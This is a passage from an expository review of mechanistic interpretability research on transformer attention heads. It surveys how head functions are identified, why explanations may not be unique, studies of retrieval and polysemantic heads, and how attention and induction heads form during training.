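Zhong and colleagues investigated what determines the choice by training many networks whose attention blended ordinary and fixed attention. Networks with mostly ordinary attention tended to learn the clock, while those with mostly fixed attention tended to learn the pizza, and the change between them was fairly sharp. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the clock. Some networks may also have combined the two methods. Most of the one-layer networks fitted neither description well, since only 34.31% had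 circular embeddings. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for later work.

In a clock network, attention helps to multiply, but in a pizza network it only brings the two numbers together. Both networks add correctly, so nobody could tell from their answers which role attention plays. Access to the internals settled the question for these two networks. This suggests that researchers can find out what attention does in a given model, but that the answer may not hold for the next one.

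*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) reports a mixture of the two outcomes. Muşat trained three transformers with the same architecture to follow chains such as "a = 3, b = a, c = b" and report the value of c. In all three, the first head that mattered linked the two members of each pair, much as a previous-token head does. The circuits differed greatly after that head, and each used four heads in total, though three would have been enough. We may therefore be able to predict a head's role from the task when the task leaves few alternatives, as it seems to for that first step.

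### Matching brackets with almost any attention pattern

Bracket matching is a good test of whether attention patterns reveal an algorithm, because the textbook method is well known. After "( [ { }", the only closing bracket allowed is "]", since "[" is the most recent bracket still open. The textbook method keeps a stack of open brackets and looks at the top one. The corresponding attention pattern would put nearly all the weight on "[", and earlier researchers had reported heads that do something like this.

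*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that a two-layer transformer doesn't need such a pattern. The proof assumes that the first layer has already computed each bracket's type and nesting depth. The second layer could then spread its attention evenly over the whole text. If the contributions of "{" and "}" are exact opposites, they cancel and leave only those of "(" and "[". These also encode depth, so the feed-forward network can pick out the deeper bracket and predict "]". A plot of this head's attention would look uniform, although the model closes every bracket correctly. Networks that Wen and colleagues trained with attention fixed in this way were over 99% accurate.

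The paper's main theorem is that, under certain technical conditions, cancellation is both necessary and sufficient for a transformer of this kind to predict perfectly at every length. It is necessary because even small remainders from matched pairs add up. If a pair that leaves a remainder is inserted a million times into a text in which "[" is still open, the remainders far outweigh everything else. The rescaling step then shrinks the total to a fixed length, which leaves almost no trace of "[", so the model can no longer predict whether "]" or ")" should come next. A second theorem shows that models that predict nearly perfectly on texts of limited length must come close to cancelling.

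The condition allows many different attention patterns. If a closing bracket's value vector is half as long as its partner's and points in the opposite direction, every later closing bracket must give it twice as much attention weight as its partner. The condition does not require brackets that are still open to receive more weight than matched ones.

The theorem concerns possible patterns, so Wen and colleagues tested whether training always finds the textbook one. They trained two-layer networks with one head per layer from 40 random starting points. The networks were at least 97% accurate on texts like those used in training, but most of their attention patterns did not resemble a stack. On one test text, the average squared difference between two networks' patterns was 2.20, or 2.27 if the networks had no position information, compared with 2.85 for patterns generated at random. The difference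 between trained networks fell to 0.24 when the researchers built a suitable first layer by hand, so narrowing the architecture can make training much more consistent.

This variety came from ordinary training, unlike most of the alternative weights in the dispute over text classifiers. But the networks were equivalent only on texts of the length they had been trained on. On texts about 16 times as long they did much worse, though those whose brackets came closer to cancelling did better than the others. Penalizing failure to cancel during training improved their accuracy. How closely the brackets cancelled predicted performance, and because this depends on both the attention weights and the value vectors, no attention plot would show it.

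Wen and colleagues prove a similar result about parameters. Suppose we choose any one matrix in a large transformer with random parameters. With high probability, we can set some of the model's parameters to zero in two different ways, so that the results approximate two quite different small transformers but the chosen matrix is the same in both. We therefore can't tell from that matrix alone which of the two it belongs to. The theorem doesn't establish how often trained models have this problem, and it doesn't undermine the copying table, which combines every matrix on the route from input to output. Wen and colleagues say their results do not contradict work on whole circuits.

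### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Examining the whole network may still not be enough. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has no attention, but it is small enough that they could list every candidate circuit and test many explanations against the field's usual standards.

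They first looked for circuits that still compute XOR when the rest of the network is removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to label every neuron in each circuit with a logical operation that fitted its activations, and found an average of 535.8 consistent labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

The same neuron can fit more than one label. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we set the threshold at 1.5. Each reading also has to fit the neurons in the next layer, but many combinations of readings do.

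Méloux and colleagues also started with an algorithm and searched for it in the network. This approach relies on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm counts as a description of a complicated system. The researcher proposes a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables and tests it by patching. For example, the algorithm might first compute "A or B" and store the result. The researcher patches the activations that supposedly hold this result and checks whether the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same replacement. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of replacements for which the outputs match.

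Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms on the XOR network and found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, even after discarding those that merely narrowed another mapping. Each algorithm had at least one of these mappings, so the network seemed to implement two different algorithms, each in more than one place.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the count, though the reduction levelled off after four operations. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

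These totals probably overstate the disagreement. Two circuits count as different even if they differ only by a neuron that doesn't affect the answer. Others may each describe one of two copies of the same mechanism, so they are incomplete but not false. XOR has only four inputs, apart from added noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A language model faces far more varied inputs and uses the same parts for many tasks, which may rule out more explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models could be different but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. That seems fair, since their counts grew with size.

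### When the mapping does the work

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping between algorithm and network can be arbitrarily flexible, every algorithm that solves a task is a perfect causal abstraction of every network that solves it.

The proof makes five assumptions. First, the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can. Second, different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no information is lost. Third, for each possible output, every layer has some pattern of activations that leads to it. Fourth, the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables. Fifth, the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for language models, though they admit that the second and third can fail.

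Given these assumptions, an unlimited mapping can in effect identify the input from its activations, look up the answer the algorithm would give after any replacement, and choose activations that make the network give the same answer. The algorithm's steps are then in the mapping rather than the network. Similarly, someone who can choose a cipher's key after seeing the coded text can decode it into any message of the same length.

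Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John and a simple algorithm that first decides whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, then picks the right name. They tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. When they used a neural network as a flexible mapping, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size with 100% accuracy. Untrained models have random parameters and can't do the task, so there was no algorithm in them to find. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the network solves the task. The two smallest models couldn't do the task even after training, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them, though less accurately than before training.

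Most researchers who use causal abstraction allow only linear mappings, which can rotate the activation space but cannot act as lookup tables. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear mapping's accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, and approached 100% only at the end. In a smaller network trained to compare pairs of vectors, linear mappings could find the algorithm's variables well in early layers but much less well in the third. With the flexible mapping, this difference disappeared. A claim about where a network computes something can therefore depend on how powerful a mapping the researcher used.

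### Choosing between accounts

Sutter and colleagues suggest using only linear mappings when there is reason to think the network encodes the relevant features linearly. They are wary of making this a general rule because other researchers have found features that do not seem linear, and because the linear mappings in their own experiments sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, which suggests that the mappings had learned part of it.

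The rule has a better justification when the claim is about what an attention head reads. A head reads the residual stream only through fixed matrices, so it can make little use of information that only a many-layered network could decode. A linear mapping is therefore close to what the head can do. The argument doesn't extend to the feed-forward networks, which might decode that information later.

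Another reply is to prefer simpler explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, point out that researchers need a standard like this because two groups had published apparently valid but incompatible explanations of the same model. They distinguish three measures of simplicity, which can rank explanations differently: the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that would generate it. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough, and ask whether we should reject a completely different explanation because it needs one more neuron.

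Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be hard to vary, meaning that no small edit would improve the balance between fit and complexity. The clock explanation of the pizza network fails this test, because adding one factor to its formula raises the variation explained from 75% to 99%. But the test compares an explanation only with slightly edited versions of itself. In the XOR example, OR and AND could both pass as labels for the neuron, since they fit equally well and are about equally simple.

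The most useful standard is probably success on new inputs, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi count among the most important virtues of an explanation. When Sutter and colleagues trained their flexible mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low, apparently because it had memorised the names. Such tests are a practical safeguard because the theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited sample. They aren't a complete safeguard, because the same mapping did generalise to new sentences with familiar names. The test is more demanding when the new inputs differ more from the old ones. For example, the bracket networks looked equally good until Wen and colleagues gave them longer texts.

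Finally, we could accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different things but make the same predictions. They add that a researcher who wants only to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that the best explanation depends on the concepts people already have and what they want to do. Someone who needs a guarantee about a safety-critical system wants more detail than someone who wants to steer a model roughly in one direction.

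Ayonrinde and Jaburi place a limit on this pluralism. They hold that a network has a unique underlying explanation in its internal structure, and that our explanations are faithful to the extent that their intermediate steps match the network's activations. On this view, a coarse explanation and a detailed one can both describe the same thing well. But comparing an algorithm's steps with a network's activations requires a mapping between them, so this definition of faithfulness has the problem that Sutter and colleagues raise. It can pick out one explanation only if we have already decided, on other grounds, which mappings are allowed.

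### "The function of this head"

On Cummins's causal-role account, a component's function is relative to the capacity we want to explain. The XOR network shows that even fixing the capacity may not single out one function, because the same neuron can contribute an OR in one good analysis and an AND in another. Cummins's account gives no reason to call only one of these the neuron's function, so the phrase "the function of this head" may wrongly suggest that there is exactly one.

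The results of interventions do not depend on which analysis we choose. If removing a head lowers the logit of "Mary" by 2 relative to a stated baseline, it does so whether we call the head a name mover or something else. The copying table does not depend on its label either. The step from these facts to a description that covers untested cases remains uncertain.

Training history often cannot settle which description to prefer either, just as it could not settle whether the induction head fails when a Dr. Moreno follows Dr. Hilty. If two descriptions imply the same outputs on every training text, they also imply the same effect on the prediction penalty, so a selected-effects account gives no grounds for choosing between them, even with a complete record of training.

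How we describe a head can matter in deployment. Suppose the explanations "this head copies surnames" and "this head copies whatever followed the current word last time" work equally well on all the letters a clinic has tested. If a doctor then changes a patient's dose, so that a letter contains "take 20 mg" and later "take 40 mg", a head of the second kind would promote the old dose after the second "take". Someone who believed the first explanation would have no reason to check for this error.

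## What surveys of heads in large models show

Nobody has analysed a large language model as completely as the small networks trained on modular addition. With thousands of heads to examine, researchers cataloguing them usually follow a quicker procedure. They design a diagnostic task, score every head by its behaviour on that task, and ablate the heads with the highest scores. If the model then gets worse at the task, they name the heads after it. How informative the name is depends on what the score measures and what else the researchers ablated.

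### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used this procedure to find out how models copy facts from long texts. They hid a short passage, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle answers. One needle recommends eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. As the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for each token that comes from the needle if the head's largest attention weight is on that token in the needle. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens for which it gets credit. Wu and colleagues averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model and set the threshold for a "retrieval head" at 0.1.

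In models from the Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral families, only 3% to 6% of heads qualified as retrieval heads, and 45% to 73% had a retrieval score of zero. Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's score below 50% on the needle test, which asks about a sentence hidden in a long text. Masking 50 random heads did much less damage. A model without its retrieval heads still wrote fluently, but it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead of the sandwich mentioned in the hidden sentence.

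The damage was also fairly specific. Masking retrieval heads lowered the F1 score by up to 23.1% on questions about recent news articles, which the model had to answer from the text. It also hurt performance on reasoning problems when the model wrote out its steps, since it then had to refer back to the question, but made little difference when the model gave only a final answer.

These results are good evidence that the heads, as a group, have a causal role in copying from long texts. They are weaker evidence about any one head, because Wu and colleagues removed many heads at once and their score doesn't measure what a head writes. A head that suppresses copying, like 10.7 in GPT-2 small, would be credited for attending to the needle's tokens even though it makes the model less likely to output them, and ablating it along with 49 others would not reveal the mistake.

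The score can also miss heads that do retrieval. A head that helps the model paraphrase a passage may score zero, because the token the model generates differs from the one the head attends to. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) raises this objection and cites evidence that the heads with high copying scores in one domain are often not the important ones in another. So a score of zero does not show that a head does something other than retrieval, contrary to what Wu and colleagues suppose.

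### Later counts and rival definitions

Wu and colleagues found that about 5% of heads were retrieval heads, however many heads a model had. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) applied the same threshold to models with wider, and therefore fewer, heads. The number of retrieval heads hardly changed, so their share rose. Wu and colleagues had also reported that models derived from the same base model use the same retrieval heads, with correlations above 0.8 between their scores. The newer paper found that further training can also add retrieval heads. In its models with 0.6 billion parameters and 128-dimensional heads, the average count rose from 4 to 7 during a further round of training, and every earlier retrieval head remained one.

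Retrieval may also depend on only part of a head. As position changes, rotary encodings rotate some dimensions of the queries and keys quickly and others slowly. In 2025, Chiang and Yogatama masked the slowly rotating dimensions of retrieval heads and found that models became much worse at answering questions about long texts. Masking the quickly rotating ones had no such effect. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) replicated this result with random and non-retrieval heads as controls.

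Researchers use "retrieval head" in different senses. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), a head counts as a retrieval head on a prompt if the correct answer is among the ten tokens that its output most strongly promotes. It counts as one for a style of prompt if it passes on at least 10% of the prompts in that style. This test measures only what the head writes, whereas Wu and colleagues' test measures only where it attends. A head that attends to the needle but suppresses it would pass their test and fail this one.

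*Causal Head Gating* (2025) uses more modest labels. The method multiplies each head's output by a gate, an adjustable number between 0 and 1. It tunes all the gates for a task twice, once with slight pressure to open them and once with slight pressure to close them. A head whose gate stays open both times is "facilitating", and one whose gate stays closed both times is "interfering". These labels describe only what the experiment measured, not how a head works.

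### A scheme borrowed from human thought

*Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the heads that other researchers had named into four stages based on accounts of how people solve problems.

| Stage | What a person does | Heads placed there |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge recalling | Remembers relevant facts | Memory heads |
| In-context identification | Works out the structure and meaning of the problem | Previous-token, duplicate-token, retrieval and name-mover heads |
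| Latent reasoning | Combines the information to reach a conclusion | Induction, inhibition, successor and truthfulness heads |
| Expression preparation | Puts the conclusion into words | Amplification and faithfulness heads |

The survey cites neuroscience for the human side of this comparison, but for models it offers an analogy. It says a head resembles the brain "as its name suggests", although "head" is an engineering term. The stages can occur in any order and repeat, and a model can skip the last one on simple tasks, so few experimental results could contradict the scheme. However, the survey also relates the stages to shallow, middle and deep layers, a claim researchers could test.

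The survey's account of the Mary and John sentence shows how its scheme can go beyond the evidence. It begins with subject and relation heads, which lead the model to recall that the answer should be a person's name, and ends with an amplification head that boosts "Mary". None of these heads is among the seven classes that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, and the survey took them from studies of other tasks. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, the name movers directly raise the logit of "Mary", but the survey places them in the identification stage, before any reasoning.

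The names also rest on different kinds of evidence. "Previous-token head" describes an operation that anyone can check on any text. Researchers found "truthfulness heads" by training classifiers on heads' activations to tell true answers from false ones. Shifting these activations in a suitable direction also made the model's answers more truthful. This is evidence that the heads' outputs carry information related to truth and can affect the answers, but it doesn't show that the heads check whether a statement is true. They might respond to phrases that often accompany popular misconceptions, in which case they would be little help with an unfamiliar falsehood.

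The scheme is a useful index to a scattered literature, but placing induction heads under "reasoning" adds no evidence about them beyond what the scores and ablations provided.

### Heads with several jobs

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, rather than a diagnostic task, to try to find out what every head in GPT-2 small does. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild another model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned list. Each direction is a candidate feature, which a researcher labels by reading the texts on which it is most active.

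Kissane and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer's attention outputs, after joining the vectors from all 12 heads end to end. Each feature's direction therefore has a separate part for each head, and the length of that part indicates how much the head contributes to the feature. If the parts for two heads have lengths 3 and 1 and the rest are zero, the two heads' shares are 75% and 25%.

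For each of the 144 heads, the researchers inspected the ten features in which the head had the largest share. For 14 heads, all ten seemed closely related. The researchers concluded that the other 130, about 90%, are polysemantic, meaning they do at least two unrelated jobs. They confirmed this for head 10.2 without the autoencoder. This head seems to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and to predict the random-looking strings at the end of some web addresses. They ablated each head in layer 10 in turn on both kinds of text, and removing 10.2 did the most damage on both.

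The abstract gives the estimate as "at least 90%", which is stronger than the evidence supports. A person judged whether the features were related, and Kissane and colleagues concede that they may have missed patterns connecting some of them. Their ranking also ignores how often a feature is active and how much it affects predictions, so a head with one common function and one extremely rare function could count as polysemantic. The figure is for one small model, and there is no comparable estimate for a large one.

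Luger and colleagues examined individual heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 on a broad range of text. An earlier study had found that one of these heads helps the model track line length. The same head also attends from "776" to "1" in "1776", which the tokeniser splits in two, and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". Its queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three jobs, which is fairly convincing evidence of polysemanticity. But the researchers could not predict exactly when the head does each job just from knowing what the jobs are. When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit they had not expected.

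Another head was known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. It seems to attend to content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, and then to copy it. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is a single job and that "answer selection" was too narrow a name, but they admit that they don't have a description precise enough to test on every example. Whether a head has one job or several therefore depends partly on whether anyone has found a description that covers everything it does.

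Heads with the same label can also behave differently. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 in GPT-2 small are both induction heads, but Kissane and colleagues found that 5.1 mostly needs two matching tokens, as when "A B C" appears and the text later reaches "A B" again, while 5.5 needs only one. When they replaced the second "A" in real examples, the average weight that 5.1 gave to "C" fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the weight from 5.5 remained at 0.43.

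### Jobs spread over several heads

A job may be spread over several heads, which makes it hard to recognise in any one of them. This is called attention superposition. Suppose two heads attend from "at" to "keep". One adds 1 to the logits of both "bay" and "mind", while the other adds 1 to "bay" and subtracts 1 from "mind". Together they add 2 to "bay" and leave "mind" unchanged. Someone who examined only one head would think its effect on "mind" needed explaining.

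In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for superposition in an 18-layer model. They trained a substitute for an attention layer in which each feature could move information through any combination of the layer's heads, and compared it with a version that limited each feature to one head. For the same accuracy, the single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features were harder to interpret. In another experiment, an autoencoder trained on heads from two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders, which suggests that some jobs are spread across layers too.

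The researchers describe these results as preliminary. The results suggest that single heads are an inefficient unit for describing what attention does, but they do not identify a particular job that is in superposition. In 2026, Luger and colleagues still had no confirmed example of such a job in a real language model. They also point out that a head can be polysemantic without superposition. A head's output has many dimensions, so it can write information about years in one direction and about line breaks in another, and later components can separate the two without using the output of other heads.

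### The same heads in different tasks

If every task had its own circuit, a catalogue of heads would be about as long as a list of everything the model can do. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether GPT-2 medium has a circuit for choosing between two names that it reuses for a second task. The second task describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. They traced both circuits with path patching and found that 25 of the 32 most important heads (78%) were in both circuits.

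In both circuits, early heads detect a repeated word and later heads copy an answer. In between, the circuit for names has inhibition heads that steer the copying heads away from the wrong name, while the circuit for colours has heads that gather information about which object the question is about. The 78% overlap depends on where the researchers set the threshold for importance, and they say they have no exact way to measure overlap. Not all pairs of tasks overlap this much. A circuit that other researchers had found for comparing numbers in GPT-2 small shared essentially nothing with the circuit for names.

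GPT-2 medium got only 49.6% of the colours right. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours, and replacing their outputs slightly improved the results. Merullo and colleagues then forced these heads, along with one negative head, to attend to the two wrong colours, which raised accuracy to 93.7%. This increase is weaker evidence than it appears, because the intervention relied on knowing which answers were wrong. Changing the inhibition heads alone provided better evidence. Accuracy rose to 81.5%, and the copying heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for names.

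The inhibition heads can suppress alternatives in either task, but they improve performance on the names task and slightly reduce it on the colours task. On Cummins's account, their causal role differs between the tasks even though the operation is much the same.

The reuse of heads across one pair of tasks does not guarantee their reuse across another. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reviews this literature and concludes that researchers should not presume either that heads are reused or that they are not. It also finds partial reuse between symbolic and ordinary-language versions of a task, but both versions required a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads might have been weighing the evidence or only producing the answer.

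### Why a head attended where it did

An attribution graph maps how features influenced one another and the prediction on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) built such graphs by replacing a model's feed-forward networks with a more interpretable substitute with only a few features active at a time. In an 18-layer model, the largest substitute led to the same most likely token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add back the remaining error so that the outputs match exactly, though the substitute may still reach them in a different way.

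The graphs also freeze the attention weights at their values in the original run, as in Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment, so that the contributions to a feature can be added up. This leaves out any influence a feature has by changing where a head attends, so a graph covers the OV circuits but not the QK circuits. When a model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph showed almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mattered mainly through its effect on the attention weights.

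The omission is more serious when the task is to choose where to attend. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly picks option B, 1945. As in the "Aunt Sally" example, the original graph showed where the answer came from but not why the model attended there.

Kamath and colleagues filled this gap by first dividing each connection in the graph among the heads that carried it. A head's share depends on its attention weight and on how strongly its OV circuit turns the first feature into the second. They then broke down the attention scores of the most important heads into contributions from pairs of features. In the history question, the heads attended to option B largely because a "correct answer" feature was active there. When the researchers suppressed this feature on B and added it to another option, the model's answer changed. They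 couldn't fully explain how the model had computed the feature, because errors in the reconstruction hid some of the inputs.

Kamath and colleagues studied how a model judges whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads, called concordance heads, attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another group, called discordance heads, attends when they don't. The interaction between "yellow" and "banana" features raises attention scores in the first group and lowers them in the second, while "red" features have the reverse effect. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the heads' queries changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguish the correct sum 18 + 5 = 23 from the incorrect 18 + 6 = 23. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first works out the right colour or sum and then compares it with the one given.

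*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides the space shared by a head's query and key vectors into small subspaces. The head's attention score is high when its query and key line up in one of them. In large language models, some of these subspaces correspond to categories of meaning and others to "binding", information about which items in a text belong together.

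### Heads, groups or interactions

On the causal-role account, any part of the model can have a function, not just a head. The experiments suggest that different capacities depend on different parts. Wu and colleagues showed that a group of heads matters for retrieval. The banana experiment supports a claim about interactions between features in certain heads. "Previous-token head" is still a reasonable label for a single head if it attends to the previous token on nearly all text.

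A training history might not identify the head as the thing that has a function either. The optimiser adjusts a head's parameters according to their combined effect on all the training texts. If linking the two halves of "1776" lowered the penalty on some texts and tracking line width lowered it on others, each of those dispositions could have a derived function, but the head as a whole would have no further function. In superposition, the optimiser would have strengthened several heads for an effect that none of them had alone.

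For most precise claims, feature interactions are the best unit, because they can specify both when a head attends somewhere and what it copies. But they depend on a list of features that may leave some out or divide them badly. Luger and colleagues found that an interaction can be clear in test sentences and much less clear in ordinary text. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of them, a head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city. On ordinary text, many of the head's strongest examples did not clearly fit this pattern, and some weren't about places.

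Heads are sometimes the right unit for practical reasons. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* describes systems that save memory by letting only retrieval heads attend to the full text. Engineers building these systems need a list of retrieval heads, even if those heads also do other things. But a list based on copying scores could omit a head that a clinic's model needs to paraphrase an old note, and the model's summaries might then leave out information they used to include.

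## How attention heads form during training

Ablating a head in a trained model can show what the head does now, but a claim that it exists because of what it does is a claim about training. On the historical account that seems to suit trained networks best, a head's function is the effect for which the optimiser strengthened it. Beckmann and Queloz report a bolder view, from Mollo and Millière, that training is a form of selection. Both views require researchers to identify which effects mattered during training, and that depends on how training changes attention.

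### The gradient for one score

For one head at one position in one training text, let sⱼ be the score for position j, aⱼ its weight, vⱼ its value vector and o = Σ aₖvₖ the head's output, ignoring the output matrix. Let L be the loss, or prediction penalty. The gradient dL/dsⱼ is the rate at which L rises as sⱼ rises, and the optimiser moves in the opposite direction.

Raising one score raises that position's weight and lowers all the others, since the weights have to sum to 1. Differentiating the softmax gives:

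daⱼ/dsⱼ = aⱼ(1 − aⱼ), and daₖ/dsⱼ = −aⱼaₖ for every other position k

Multiplying these changes by the value vectors and adding them up gives the change in the head's output:

do/dsⱼ = aⱼvⱼ − aⱼ Σ aₖvₖ = aⱼ(vⱼ − o)

By the chain rule, the gradient for the score is then:

dL/dsⱼ = aⱼ(vⱼ − o) · dL/do

The last factor is a vector that gives the loss's sensitivity to each entry of the output. The dot product is negative when vⱼ would lower the loss more than the current mixture o does, so the optimiser raises the score. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) uses the term "advantage" for how much more vⱼ would lower the loss than o does. It proves the result for softmax attention and conjectures a similar rule for other architectures that route information by content.

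Suppose the attention scores are 2, 1 and 0, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The output is then (0.76, 0.24). If the loss falls only when the second entry of the output rises, so that dL/do = (0, −1), then only the second value helps reduce the loss.

| Position | Weight | vⱼ − o | Gradient for the score | Score after a step of size 1 | New weight |
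|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | (0.24, −0.24) | 0.16 | 1.84 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.24 | (−0.76, 0.76) | −0.18 | 1.18 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.09 | (0.24, −0.24) | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.09 |

The first and third positions have the same useless value, but the first score falls about seven times as far because its weight is larger.

A position with almost no weight gets almost no gradient, even if its value would help a lot. If the helpful position in the example had a weight of 0.001, its gradient would be about −0.001. If all the values were the same, each would equal o and no score would change. So training can improve where a head attends only once the head's values differ in some way that affects the loss. The gradient for a value is aⱼ · dL/do, which is tiny where the head does not attend, so training can improve the QK and OV circuits only when each is partly in place for the other.

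### From single scores to shared matrices

The optimiser can't set a score directly. The score between positions i and j is xᵢW_QW_Kᵀxⱼᵀ/√d, and only the matrices persist from one text to the next. If we treat W_QW_Kᵀ as a single matrix M, its gradient is:

dL/dM = (1/√d) Σ (dL/dsᵢⱼ) xᵢᵀxⱼ

The sum runs over every pair of positions in every text in the batch. Suppose 90 texts mention Dr. Hilty twice, while another ten mention Dr. Hilty and then Dr. Moreno. If each text contributes about equally to the sum, the 90 outweigh the ten, and the head attends more to "Hilty" in all 100, which makes the model's predictions worse in the ten.

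This gives "by-product" a fairly precise meaning. An effect helped to strengthen the head if the terms from the occasions when it occurred pushed the parameters in the direction they actually moved. Promoting "Hilty" before "Moreno" is a by-product because it results from training, but the terms from the occasions when it happened pushed the matrices the other way. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every gradient and loss value during training, so a developer could in principle separate these terms. Common optimisers such as Adam make it harder to trace each term's contribution because they rescale each step according to earlier gradients. The terms also show what pushed the head, but not whether it would have formed without that push.

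The rule for a single score looks a little like natural selection. Biologists model the growth of a variant's share of a population as that share multiplied by the variant's advantage over the average, and the attention gradient has the same form. But the gradient compares positions within one text, and each new text has its own positions, so this is not selection among heads.

### The sudden appearance of induction heads

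Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads form abruptly. They measured in-context learning, a model's ability to benefit from context, by comparing its loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th. Early in training, the difference was under 0.15 nats, their unit of loss. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose to about 0.4 nats, which means that the correct 500th token gets, on a geometric average, about 1.5 times the probability of the correct 50th. The difference then stayed level in models of very different sizes.

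Heads that pass the induction test appeared during the same period, and the loss briefly fell more steeply. One-layer models, which can't form ordinary induction heads, showed neither change. The models' predictions also changed as expected. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel, models became better at completing "Dursleys", which recurs, and worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

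Two things can happen together without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head blend the key at every position with the key before it:

new keyⱼ = σ · keyⱼ + (1 − σ) · keyⱼ₋₁

Here σ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The second term serves as a previous-token head, so a single layer is enough for induction. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than they did without the change.

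This result is evidence against one rival explanation, that many mechanisms became possible at once because the models were learning around then to use one layer's output in the next. A one-layer model has no next layer, so the explanation can't apply to it. But blended keys would help any mechanism that depends on the preceding token, so the experiment isn't specific to induction heads. The ablations provide more specific evidence, because removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning.

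Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence, and the grades fall as the models get larger.

| Claim about in-context learning | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward networks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some of it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

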